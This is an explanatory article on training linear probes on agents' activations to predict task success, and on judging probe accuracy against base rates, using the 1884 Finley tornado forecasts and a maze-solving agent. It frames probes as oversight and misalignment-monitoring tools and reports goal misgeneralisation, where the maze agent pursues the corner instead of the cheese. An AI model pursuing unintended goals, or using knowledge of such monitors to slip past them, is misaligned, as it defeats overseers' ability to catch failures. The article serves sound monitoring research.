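# Linear probes for whether an agent will reach its goal, and how to judge their accuracy against the base rate

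## What a linear probe is and what it is compared with

A linear probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained to predict something from a neural network's internal activations. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output, often thousands at every layer. Training the probe does not change the network's own weights. Researchers first used probes to study image classifiers and now also train them on agents, systems that pursue a goal over a series of actions, such as a network that steers a mouse through a maze or a language model that shops on a website.

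If a probe can predict from the network's internals, partway through an episode (one attempt at a task, from start to success or failure), whether such an agent will reach its goal, an overseer could stop a hopeless run early or step in before a harmful one finishes. An accuracy figure like 80% doesn't show on its own whether a probe can do this. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, anyone can reach 80% accuracy without a probe by predicting success every time.

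The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of an image network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the sixteenth.

Interest in agents' goals also comes from AI safety. In 2023, researchers in the field argued that any agent that steers towards a target must contain "internal target information", which distinguishes the actions that lead to the target from those that do not. The agent uses this information to choose actions, so it must exist before the agent reaches the target, and an overseer who could find it would have advance warning. The researchers also expected it to be extremely hard to find in a neural network. By 2026, monitoring systems were already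 using probes for other purposes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind probes that flag cyber-attack requests to Google's public models, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring.

### The recipe

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a complete example of an outcome probe in *Doomed from the Start*. They ran three small language models as agents in two text environments. In TextCraft, the agent crafts an item by working through recipes, and in WebShop, it searches for and buys a product that matches a request. They collected 800 episodes for each pairing of model and environment.

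Training a probe starts with recording the model's activations at a chosen layer and moment. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, it passes a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. Ruan and colleagues recorded this vector at the last token of the agent's action in each round, using one layer per model, such as layer 20 for Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 14 for Llama-3.2-3B.

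What a probe measures depends on when the activations are taken. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses activations from before the model starts its answer, so the prediction can't draw on how the attempt unfolds. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses the last token of each action, just before the environment executes it, and averages over the episode. It leaves out closing commands such as "submit" and "exit", because a probe could otherwise score well just by detecting them. The average is available only after the agent has finished acting, so this kind of probe evaluates a completed run more than it predicts the outcome in advance.

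Each episode then gets a label of 1 if the agent reached its goal and 0 if it did not. Ruan and colleagues predict failure instead, which only swaps the labels. Labelling by final outcome is crude because a sensible opening move in a failed run gets the same label as the mistake that caused the failure. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) instead estimates a reward for each step by sampling trajectories from the agent's policy, then turns these rewards into success and failure labels with a procedure that bounds the chance of a labelling error.

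With activations h and labels in hand, the researcher fits

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here p is the predicted probability of success, w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The sum w·h + b can be any number, and the sigmoid converts it to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a sum of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to maximize the probability the probe assigns to the observed outcomes.

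Fitted this way, the probe overfits. A residual-stream vector in models of this size has a few thousand coordinates, and with only 800 episodes, some weighted sum of them will usually separate the successes from the failures perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe that overfits like this measures nothing. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights. An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the quantity that training minimises, which shrinks all the weights and splits the weight equally between two coordinates that carry the same signal. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only a few coordinates.

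The choice between an L1 and an L2 penalty may not matter much. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used L2 on raw activations and L1 on the outputs of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of features, few of them active at once). They tuned the strength of the penalty but saw no difference in performance when they varied its type.

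Finally, the researcher scores the probe on held-out episodes, which were not used in training. In the TextCraft data, each of 100 tasks appears eight times. If a random fifth of the episodes is held out, nearly every one of them shares its task with episodes in the training data. A probe could then score well by identifying the task from the activations and predicting that task's success rate in the training data. A grouped split prevents this by putting all episodes of a task in either the training set or the held-out set, so that a held-out fifth consists of 20 tasks and their 160 episodes. Ruan and colleagues group by task throughout. Tillman and Mossing do the equivalent for a question-answering dataset with several answers to each question.

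Choosing the layer can leak information too, because a probe selected by its test score can score well partly by luck. If 100 probes guess randomly and independently on 100 test episodes, half of which are successes, the best probe will typically get about 62 right. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* avoids this problem by training one probe for every combination of layer and token position, selecting one, and evaluating it on the test data only once.

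Even a properly held-out test measures a probe's accuracy only under conditions like those in the test data. A linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed about 14% of the attack requests in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones.

### Why the probe stays linear

When detection is the only goal, a more flexible model trained on the same activations often does better than a linear probe. The best new designs of Kramár and colleagues, which were not linear, had a weighted error of about 2.5%, compared with 6.2% for the plain linear probe.

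Using a linear probe makes sense when the question is about the network itself. A large enough model trained on an agent's activations could learn to find the path through a maze even if the activations merely copied the maze's image, so its success would reveal little about the agent. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations, so it can't work out the path in this way. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), it succeeds only where the network has already organised the information as a separable variable.

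This is a strict requirement. Suppose an agent and its target stand at random positions a and g in a corridor, and the activations contain a and g but not the distance |a − g|. Everything one needs to work out the distance is there. Yet the best linear fit to the distance is a constant, no better than always guessing the average, because long distances occur just as often with the agent at the left end as at the right. If the network also computes the distance, and some activation holds it, the probe recovers it exactly. So when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in some other arrangement. (Success needs care as well, since even the random layers of an untrained network can help a linear classifier.)

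Fitting a linear classifier of this kind is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio noted, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and a bad score is unlikely to come from a failure of optimisation.

### What the probe predicts

"Goal-relevant information" can mean anything that an agent could use to reach its goal or that predicts whether it will, such as the target's location, its distance, a plan, or the expected chance of success. Probes for these need different labels, and a good score on one is weak evidence that probes for the others would score well.

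The most direct target for a probe is the outcome, meaning whether the agent reaches its goal. However, a probe can predict success without detecting a goal inside the network. If an agent fails more often in large mazes, and its activations carry information about maze size, as seems very likely, then the probe can predict success by detecting size alone.

To train a probe for the target's location or distance, researchers can take the labels from the environment at the moment of recording, without waiting for the episode to end. For distance, they fit a linear regression and report the error in squares or steps, whereas for an outcome probe they would report accuracy. Good results suggest that the network has located the target, but the agent may still fail to reach it.

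Such a probe can only detect what varies between recordings. The 2023 researchers illustrated this with a toy thermostat, a network with a fixed target temperature T* and two hidden units. Given the room temperature T, one unit computes max(0, T* − T) and the other computes max(0, T − T*). The activations encode the distance from the target, but the target is stored in the network's weights and never changes, so a probe has nothing to correlate it with. An agent that always wants the same thing could therefore have a definite goal that no probe of this kind would find.

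A probe for an agent's plan predicts something different, such as the subgoal the agent is working towards, the route it will take, or its action several steps from now. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports probes for the current subgoal in a grid world. The probed network was trained to continue recordings of goal-directed behaviour that had no subgoal labels. Accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. Guessing could give 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no outcome, but only 25% with four equally common subgoals. A plan probe may work very well even on runs that all fail, because an agent can have a clear plan that doesn't reach the goal.

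### Activation probes and outside-feature regressions

A logistic regression, p = sigmoid(w·x + b), can take any list of numbers x as input. It is a linear probe when x contains the network's activations, and an outside-feature regression when x contains facts that an observer can measure without looking inside the network, such as the size of the maze or the number of error messages so far. The two are easy to confuse because both produce weights and an accuracy, especially in a summary that reads only "logistic regression predicts success". If the distance between a mouse and its cheese predicts success with 80% accuracy, we learn something about mazes and how the agent behaves in them, but not whether the network computes that distance.

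Ruan and colleagues fitted a "surface scorer" alongside their probe, using five features: the average log-probability of the tokens in the current action, the same average over earlier rounds, the number of generated tokens, the length of the text so far, and the number of earlier rounds in which the environment's reply contained words like "error" or "invalid". *LLMs Encode Their Failures* includes a simpler baseline, the number of words in the prompt.

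These regressions are most useful as a baseline. If five simple features, such as the number of error messages, predict as well as several thousand activations, the overseer doesn't need to read the activations. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) compares hidden states with observable metadata and surface text in this way, and describes its claims as predictive rather than causal. The distinction matters because even a probe that beats every outside feature may detect information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers need to change the activation and observe whether the agent's behaviour changes.

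### Accuracy and its alternatives

One invented example can illustrate all the measures. The agent succeeds in seven of ten held-out episodes and fails in three. A probe gives success probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 to the seven successes, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three failures.

The base rate is the share of cases in which the outcome occurs, here 70%. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, where a score above 0.5 counts as predicting success. The probe misclassifies the success at 0.4 and the failure at 0.6, so its accuracy is 80%. The majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome, is 70%. The probe is therefore ten percentage points more accurate than the baseline, a difference of one episode.

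Base rates differ widely between datasets. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) analysed two collections of coding-agent runs, with failure rates of 83.3% and 52.1%. An accuracy of 80% would be below the majority-class baseline on the first collection and 28 points above it on the second. The base rate can also change from round to round within a dataset. Over a third of Ruan and colleagues' episodes end within two rounds, and those still running at round four may well succeed more or less often than the full set, so each round needs its own baseline.

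AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs. The probe scores the success higher in every pair except the one with the success at 0.4 and the failure at 0.6, so its AUROC is 20/21, or about 0.95. A rule that gives every episode the same score has an AUROC of 0.5 at any base rate, because every pair is a tie.

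Two further measures score the predicted probabilities directly. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, 0 or 1, so the success at 0.4 contributes 0.6² = 0.36. Log loss is the mean negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and the same success contributes −ln 0.4 = 0.92. Lower is better for both. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. When an event given a probability of 0.01 happens, it contributes 0.98 to the Brier score, which can never exceed 1, and 4.6 to log loss, which has no upper limit. For either measure, the natural baseline, equivalent to the majority rule, is to predict the base rate, 0.7, every time.

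| | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | 70% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| The probe | 80% | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| The probe, every probability halved | 30% | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.75 |

The last row shows why one measure is rarely enough. Halving every probability doesn't change the order of the episodes, so the AUROC stays at 0.95. But every probability is now below 0.5, so accuracy drops to 30%, and the probe does worse than a constant prediction on both the Brier score and log loss.

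## What a gain over the majority class does and does not show

Weather forecasters faced the base-rate problem in 1884. From March to May, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. He published the percentage of forecasts that came true, and most of his monthly figures were above 95%. Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996) combines all the forecasts in one table, and *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a forecast verification page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, has the same counts.

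| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680), or 96.6% of the time. Someone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed this out within two months. He thought Finley's mistake was treating the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare.

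Gilbert proposed two other scores. The first divides the hits by the number of cases where Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which leaves out the 2,680 uneventful cases and gives 28/123 = 0.228. But 100 warnings issued at random would have hit 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.82 tornadoes on average. Gilbert's second score subtracts these chance hits from the top and bottom of the fraction, which gives 26.18/121.18 = 0.216. According to *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024), statisticians now call the 1.82 the expected frequency under independence. It is the basis of the chi-squared test, which Karl Pearson extended to tables like this one only in 1904.

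The logician C. S. Peirce replied in November with a different score. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley had warned of, 28/51, and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases with a warning, 72/2,752, to get 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. A constant forecast scores 0 on this measure, random warnings score 0 on average, and a perfect forecaster scores 1. Peirce's figure is much higher than Gilbert's because he divides the 72 false alarms by 2,752, so they lower the score by only 0.026. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, considers this a weakness of the score.

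The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen doubted that any single number could express the worth of a forecast, and preferred to compare what happened after each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts. A tornado was therefore about 33 times as likely after a warning, so the forecasts clearly carried information. They were still less accurate than always forecasting "no tornado", because even after a warning the chance of a tornado was well below one half, and so every warning lowered the expected accuracy.

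Stephenson shows that if Finley had tossed a coin after each tornado warning and withdrawn about half of them, his accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%, but he would have warned of 14 tornadoes instead of 28.

Stephenson also expresses the association as an odds ratio. The odds of a tornado were 28 to 72 after a warning and 23 to 2,680 otherwise, and the first figure is about 45 times the second. (The CAWCR page describes this as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit, which can't be right, since 72 of the 100 warnings were false alarms.)

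Whether a warning is worth issuing is a separate matter. Murphy cites an 1890 paper by Nichols, who argued that the more an event matters, the lower the probability that justifies a warning. Likewise, an overseer of agents may well be justified in stopping a run that has a 28% chance of ending in serious damage, even though it most likely won't.

### Information that leaves accuracy unchanged

A probe can have the same problem without any rare events. Suppose half of an agent's episodes are easy and succeed with probability 0.88, while the other half are hard and succeed with probability 0.52. A probe detects only whether an episode is easy or hard. In 100 typical episodes, the outcomes are as follows.

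| | Success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| Hard | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The base rate is 70%. The best guess is success for both easy episodes, where it is right 44 times in 50, and hard episodes, where it is right 26 times in 50. The best possible accuracy is therefore (44 + 26)/100 = 70%, the same as the majority rule's.

AUROC does change. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one success and one failure. The probe ranks a pair correctly when the success is easy and the failure is hard, which happens in 44 × 24 = 1,056 pairs. It ranks 26 × 6 = 156 pairs incorrectly. In the other 888, both episodes are easy or both are hard, so they tie and each pair counts as half. The AUROC is (1,056 + 444)/2,100 = 0.71.

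The information can also be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. For an event with probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Without the probe, the uncertainty about the outcome is H(0.70) = 0.881 bits. With the probe, it is H(0.88) = 0.529 bits for an easy episode and H(0.52) = 0.999 bits for a hard one, an average of 0.764. The probe therefore removes 0.881 − 0.764 = 0.117 bits of uncertainty per episode, about 13% of the original. By the same calculation, Finley's forecasts removed 0.032 of 0.131 bits, or about a quarter. That is a larger share than the probe removes, even though his forecasts were less accurate than the constant rule.

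An overseer could use those 0.117 bits to choose which episodes to inspect. With time for only 50 of the 100, they would find 24 of the 30 failures by picking the hard episodes, compared with about 15 by picking at random.

Accuracy changes only when the information moves a predicted probability across 0.5. If the two success probabilities were 0.92 and 0.48, the base rate would still be 70%, but accuracy would rise to 72% because the best guess for a hard episode would be failure. A small change in the probabilities can therefore determine whether a probe beats the baseline.

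This also affects significance tests. *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence that testing a classifier's accuracy can be underpowered, meaning that it often misses real differences between two populations. The example above is an extreme case, because no number of episodes would push the best accuracy above 70%. A chi-squared test on the same 100 episodes detects the difference, with a value of 15.4. A value this large or larger would occur less than once in 10,000 samples if easy and hard episodes were equally likely to succeed.

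### Luck that raises accuracy

The opposite mistake is to credit a probe with a gain that comes from chance. If a classifier's true accuracy is p and it is scored on n independent cases, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured and true accuracy) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a useless feature tested on 200 cases, half of them successes, the true accuracy is 50%, so the standard error is √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points.

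Suppose a researcher tests 100 useless features on those 200 cases and reports the best. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best feature should score about 50 + 2.5 × 3.5, or close to 59%. If the researcher can also reverse a feature, so that 41% counts as 59%, the best should reach nearly 60%. Features from the same network are usually correlated, so they behave like a smaller number of independent ones, which lowers these figures somewhat.

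A score of 59% can look convincing. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, calculated how high an accuracy must be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. For c equally common classes, the probability of at least z correct answers out of n by guessing is

P = Σ (from i = z to n) C(n, i) (1/c)^i (1 − 1/c)^(n−i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. Their thresholds for two classes fall as the number of cases grows.

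| Cases | p < 0.05 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 62.5% | 67.5% | 75% |
| 100 | 58% | 62% | 65% |
| 200 | 56% | 58% | 61% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 55.2% | 57% |

These thresholds apply to a single test. If 100 useless features are each tested on 200 cases, the accuracy of the best one will on average pass the threshold for p < 0.01. If the features are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds 58% accuracy is over 60%.

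Combrisson and Jerbi wrote for neuroscientists, who train classifiers on brain recordings much as interpretability researchers train probes on activations. They generated 100 datasets of noise with random labels and trained three kinds of classifier on them. With small samples, the classifiers reached 70% accuracy or more on two classes, although their true accuracy was 50%. The researchers measured all of these accuracies on held-out data using cross-validation, in which one splits the data into parts (folds), holds out each in turn, and trains on the rest. Changing the number of folds or repeating the procedure 20 times made almost no difference, and holding out one sample at a time made the scores more variable. They found the same pattern in real brain recordings made before a stimulus appeared, when there was nothing to decode.

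The thresholds also assume equally common classes. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, always predicting success will pass every threshold for 100 or more cases. The 1/c in the formula has to change, but the comparison described below is better even with that change.

The standard error also depends on whether the episodes are independent. Suppose 200 episodes come from 25 tasks with eight attempts each, and the agent either always solves a task or always fails it. The researcher then has only 25 independent cases, and the standard error of the accuracy from guessing is 10 percentage points instead of 3.5. Real agents fall between this case and full independence.

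### Guarding against a lucky winner

The simplest remedy is an untouched test set, as in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. If the best of the 100 features is useless, its expected score on 200 new cases is 50%, however well it did before. If a researcher then tests another feature on the same 200 cases, those cases become part of the selection.

When there are too few episodes to set some aside, researchers can use nested cross-validation. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, a review of methods in brain imaging, notes that cross-validation is used both to measure a decoder's performance and to tune its settings. Nesting separates the two uses. With 200 episodes, a researcher might hold out 40, run ordinary cross-validation on the other 160 to choose a feature, a layer and a penalty, and then score the chosen probe once on the 40. The researcher repeats this for the other four sets of 40 and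 averages the five scores. Each round may choose a different feature, so the average measures how well the whole selection procedure works, not how well any one feature works. Both the inner and outer splits should keep episodes of the same task together.

A permutation test shows how high the best score could get by luck. The researcher shuffles the outcome labels among the episodes, which breaks any real link with the activations, and then repeats the entire analysis, including the choice of the best feature. Doing this 1,000 times gives 1,000 best scores that are due to luck. If only ten of them match or beat the real score, luck would produce a score at least that high about 1% of the time. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex* uses this kind of correction, comparing each accuracy with the maximum across all the tests in the shuffled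 data. Because the shuffled analyses use the same overlapping features as the real one, the researcher doesn't have to guess how many of the tests are independent.

Permutation is also safer than the binomial formula when the score comes from cross-validation. The training sets of different folds overlap, so the results are not independent, and Combrisson and Jerbi warn that the formula can then give p-values that are too small. *MVPA 7*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, recommends the binomial test without cross-validation and a permutation test with it. In Combrisson and Jerbi's simulations, the two methods gave similar thresholds, though permutation was slightly stricter for small samples. If all eight attempts at a task usually have the same outcome, the shuffle must move them as a block, or the shuffled data will vary less than the real data.

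A quicker method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity* applies it to 14 tests on 300 balanced trials, which raises the number of correct trials needed to count as better than chance from 167 to 175. With 100 features and 200 cases, each feature has to reach p < 0.0005, which takes 124 correct answers, or 62%. The best of 100 useless features typically scores 59%, so it would be rejected. But the correction also misses some useful features, since one with a true accuracy of 60% would fall short more often than not.

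### The share of errors removed

Even a real gain of ten points can be large or small. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the baseline's errors, while going from 85% to 95% removes two-thirds of them. The formula

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

puts gains on this scale. It equals 0 when the probe matches the baseline and 1 when the probe is perfect. A probe with 80% accuracy and a 70% baseline scores 0.10/0.30 = 0.33, so it removes a third of the errors.

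Finley scores −0.86, because he made 95 errors and the constant rule made 51. Doolittle, a mathematician who joined the dispute, applied the same formula in 1888 and got +0.355, because he compared Finley with a forecaster who issues 100 warnings at random and would be right about 95% of the time. Both calculations are correct, so a figure for "errors removed" means little without a named baseline. A regression on the features of a maze, or a forecast from each task's past success rate, can be a stronger baseline than the majority rule. Doolittle had little faith in his own figure, because he thought it pointless to average such different kinds of prediction. He wrote that removing chance from the average "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

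The formula has the same limitations as accuracy. The probe that separates easy from hard episodes scores 0, although it provides 0.117 bits of information. The score also changes with the base rate, even if a probe always flags 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes.

| Episodes that fail | Probe's accuracy | Majority-class baseline | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 50% | 70% |
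| 30% | 87% | 70% | 57% |
| 10% | 89% | 90% | −10% |

The probe's accuracy rises from row to row while the share of the majority rule's errors that it removes falls below zero. This makes it risky to rank probes from different studies by that share. The share also becomes unstable when the majority rule is very accurate. If 95 of 100 test episodes succeed, the majority rule makes five errors, so one more correct answer from the probe raises the share by 20 percentage points.

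### Comparing two predictors on the same cases

A probe and its baseline normally make predictions about the same test episodes, so a significance test should account for this pairing. Suppose the majority rule is right on 140 of 200 episodes (70%) and a probe on 152 (76%). If these were separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.4 points, and a six-point gain could easily be luck. But the two predictors agree on most episodes, and the difference in accuracy comes only from the episodes where they disagree.

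McNemar's test uses only the episodes that one predictor got right and the other got wrong. If the two were equally accurate, each would be right on about half of these, like tosses of a fair coin. Suppose the probe and the majority rule disagree on 16 episodes, with the probe right on 14 and the rule on two. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about 0.4% of the time, so the gain is probably real. If they instead disagree on 60 episodes and the split is 36 to 24, the gain is again 12 episodes, but a fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The probe's accuracy and the rule's accuracy are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell the cases apart if a paper reports only those two figures.

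When the baseline always predicts success, the probe disagrees with it exactly when it predicts failure. The probe therefore gains accuracy only if more than half of its failure predictions are right. Finley's warnings were right 28 times and wrong 72 times. McNemar's test confirms that he was less accurate than the constant rule, since a fair coin would produce such a split far less than once in 10,000 tries. Yet his Peirce score of 0.523 has a standard error of 0.069 in Stephenson's calculation, which puts it more than seven standard errors above zero. So his forecasts were both significantly worse than the constant rule at being right and significantly better than chance at separating the two kinds of weather. (Both calculations treat the forecasts as independent. Neighbouring districts on the same afternoon probably weren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

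McNemar's test also assumes independent cases, so it doesn't suit repeated attempts at the same task. One alternative is the bootstrap, which CAWCR lists among the usual ways to put confidence intervals on forecast scores. The researcher draws whole tasks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test set, then calculates the difference between probe and baseline on the drawn tasks. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference varies. The method works equally well for AUROC or the Brier score.

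### Balanced accuracy and proper scores

Some researchers remove the majority rule's advantage by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. Any constant prediction then scores 50%, whatever the base rate. Finley's balanced accuracy is (54.9% + 97.4%)/2 = 76%. This is Peirce's score of 0.523 on a different scale, since (1 + 0.523)/2 is also 76%.

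If the probe for easy and hard episodes predicts failure for every hard one, it gets 44 of the 70 successes and 24 of the 30 failures right. Its balanced accuracy is 71%, and its ordinary accuracy is 68%, two points below the majority rule. Balanced accuracy describes how well the probe would do if successes and failures were equally common, or if a missed failure mattered 70/30 times as much as a false alarm. It doesn't show that most of the probe's warnings would be right in practice, and here 26 of the 50 would be false alarms.

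The Brier score and log loss are proper scores, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is lowest when p = q. Yates credits the score to another meteorologist, Glenn Brier, who introduced it in 1950.

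Compared with the constant forecast, forecasting 0.88 for the easy episodes and 0.52 for the hard ones lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.178 and the log loss from 0.611 to 0.530. The drop in log loss is 0.081 nats, or 0.117 bits, the same information as before. A proper score therefore shows the gain that accuracy does not, provided that the probe's probabilities are close to the true ones.

To be fair, the baseline's constant forecast should also be the success rate in the training episodes, not the test episodes. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton made a similar point in 1889, when he objected that Gilbert had measured skill against the frequency of events in the forecast period itself instead of using earlier records. If 80% of the training episodes succeed and only 70% of the test episodes do, the constant forecast is 0.80, and its Brier score on the test set is 0.22. A constant forecast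 of 0.70 would score 0.21.

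## Predicting a maze agent's choice from features of the maze

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Other researchers later tried to predict whether one of these networks would reach the cheese, using regressions based only on distances measured on the map of the maze. These regressions are not probes, because they don't use the network's activations, but they set the accuracy that a probe on the same network would have to beat.

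### The network and where it goes

Langosco and colleagues were studying goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. In their simplest maze experiment, the cheese always lay in the top-right corner during training. When they then put it in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. (According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the idea of such a task goes back to Hubinger in 2019.)

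They also trained 15 networks, numbered n = 1 to 15, on more varied mazes. During training, the cheese for network n was on a random free square in the top-right n × n area. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the network with n = 5. This network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image. At each step it receives a 64 × 64 pixel picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. It has no memory of earlier steps. Training covered 100,000 generated mazes and 200 million steps. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. By the end of training, such a network gets the cheese almost every time.

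The mouse starts at the bottom left of a maze that ranges from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. In one maze it came within three squares of the cheese and continued to the corner. In others it reached neither the cheese nor the corner and settled somewhere along the right-hand side.

Many mazes don't test the mouse's preference, because the cheese lies on the way to the corner. In the rest, the mouse follows one path until it forks, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. Mini and colleagues call the fork the decision square. They wanted to know whether they could use a few facts about the maze to predict if the mouse would reach the cheese.

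### Two regressions and two base rates

Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) published a first answer in a blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, which has the same title as their paper. They fitted a logistic regression with four features to runs in 8,000 random mazes and validated it on 2,000 more.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −2.786 |
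| Decision square to cheese, steps | −1.084 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.623 |
| Decision square to top-right 5 × 5 area, straight line | +1.326 |

"Steps" means the length of the path through the maze, and "straight line" means the distance ignoring walls. A negative coefficient means that the mouse is less likely to get the cheese when that distance is greater. The regression predicted the outcome correctly in 83.3% of the validation mazes. The mouse got the cheese in 69.1% of them, which is the majority-class baseline.

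Grietzer, who ran the statistics, started from 11 features. He dropped each in turn and kept the four whose removal lowered test accuracy, then tried dropping each of the four and adding back each of the other seven. He scored all 22 comparisons on test mazes, so the 83.3% accuracy is probably a little too high. But with 2,000 mazes its standard error would be about 0.8 points, and chance variation of that size can't explain the 14.2-point gain.

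In a more careful analysis, Mini and colleagues ran the network once in each of 10,000 new mazes. They discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 area, where it had always been during training. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes. A regression on three features predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

The choice of mazes matters a lot to these figures. Suppose the mouse got the cheese in all of the 4,761 discarded mazes, which can't be far wrong, since most of them required no choice. Over the full 10,000, always predicting "cheese" would then be right 85.0% of the time. The three-feature regression, if it also predicted "cheese" in every easy maze, would be right 90.8% of the time. Its accuracy would look much better than 82.4%, while its gain over the baseline would shrink from 11.0 points to 5.8. The regression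 would know exactly as much about the mouse as before. (The share of the baseline's errors that it removes stays at 38% either way, because the easy mazes add no errors to either count.)

This doesn't explain why the blog post's base rate is 69.1% and the paper's 71.4%, because the blog post also considered only mazes with a decision square. The paper left out mazes with cheese in the top-right area, but that should have lowered its base rate, if anything. The gap is less than two standard errors, so it may well be due to chance. Relative to these base rates, the blog post's accuracy of 83.3% and the paper's 82.4% are further apart than they look. The blog post's four features removed 46% of the baseline's errors, and the paper's three removed 38%.

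### Eleven distances, one at a time

To choose features for the paper, the team first tested each of the 11 candidates alone. Ten are distances between five pairs of places, each measured both in steps and in a straight line. The eleventh is the distance of the cheese from the bottom-left corner of the 25 × 25 grid, a crude measure of how far up and to the right it lies. Each feature's accuracy is an average over 1,000 random splits of the mazes into 80% for training and 20% for testing.

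| Feature used alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right 5 × 5 area, straight line | 77.5% |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 75.4% |
| Cheese to top-right 5 × 5 area, steps | 73.5% |
| Cheese to top-right square, steps | 73.2% |
| *Always predict "cheese"* | *71.4%* |
| Cheese to bottom-left of grid, straight line | 71.3% |
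| Decision square to top-right square, straight line | 71.2% |
| Decision square to top-right square, steps | 70.9% |
| Decision square to top-right 5 × 5 area, steps | 70.8% |
| Decision square to top-right 5 × 5 area, straight line | 70.8% |

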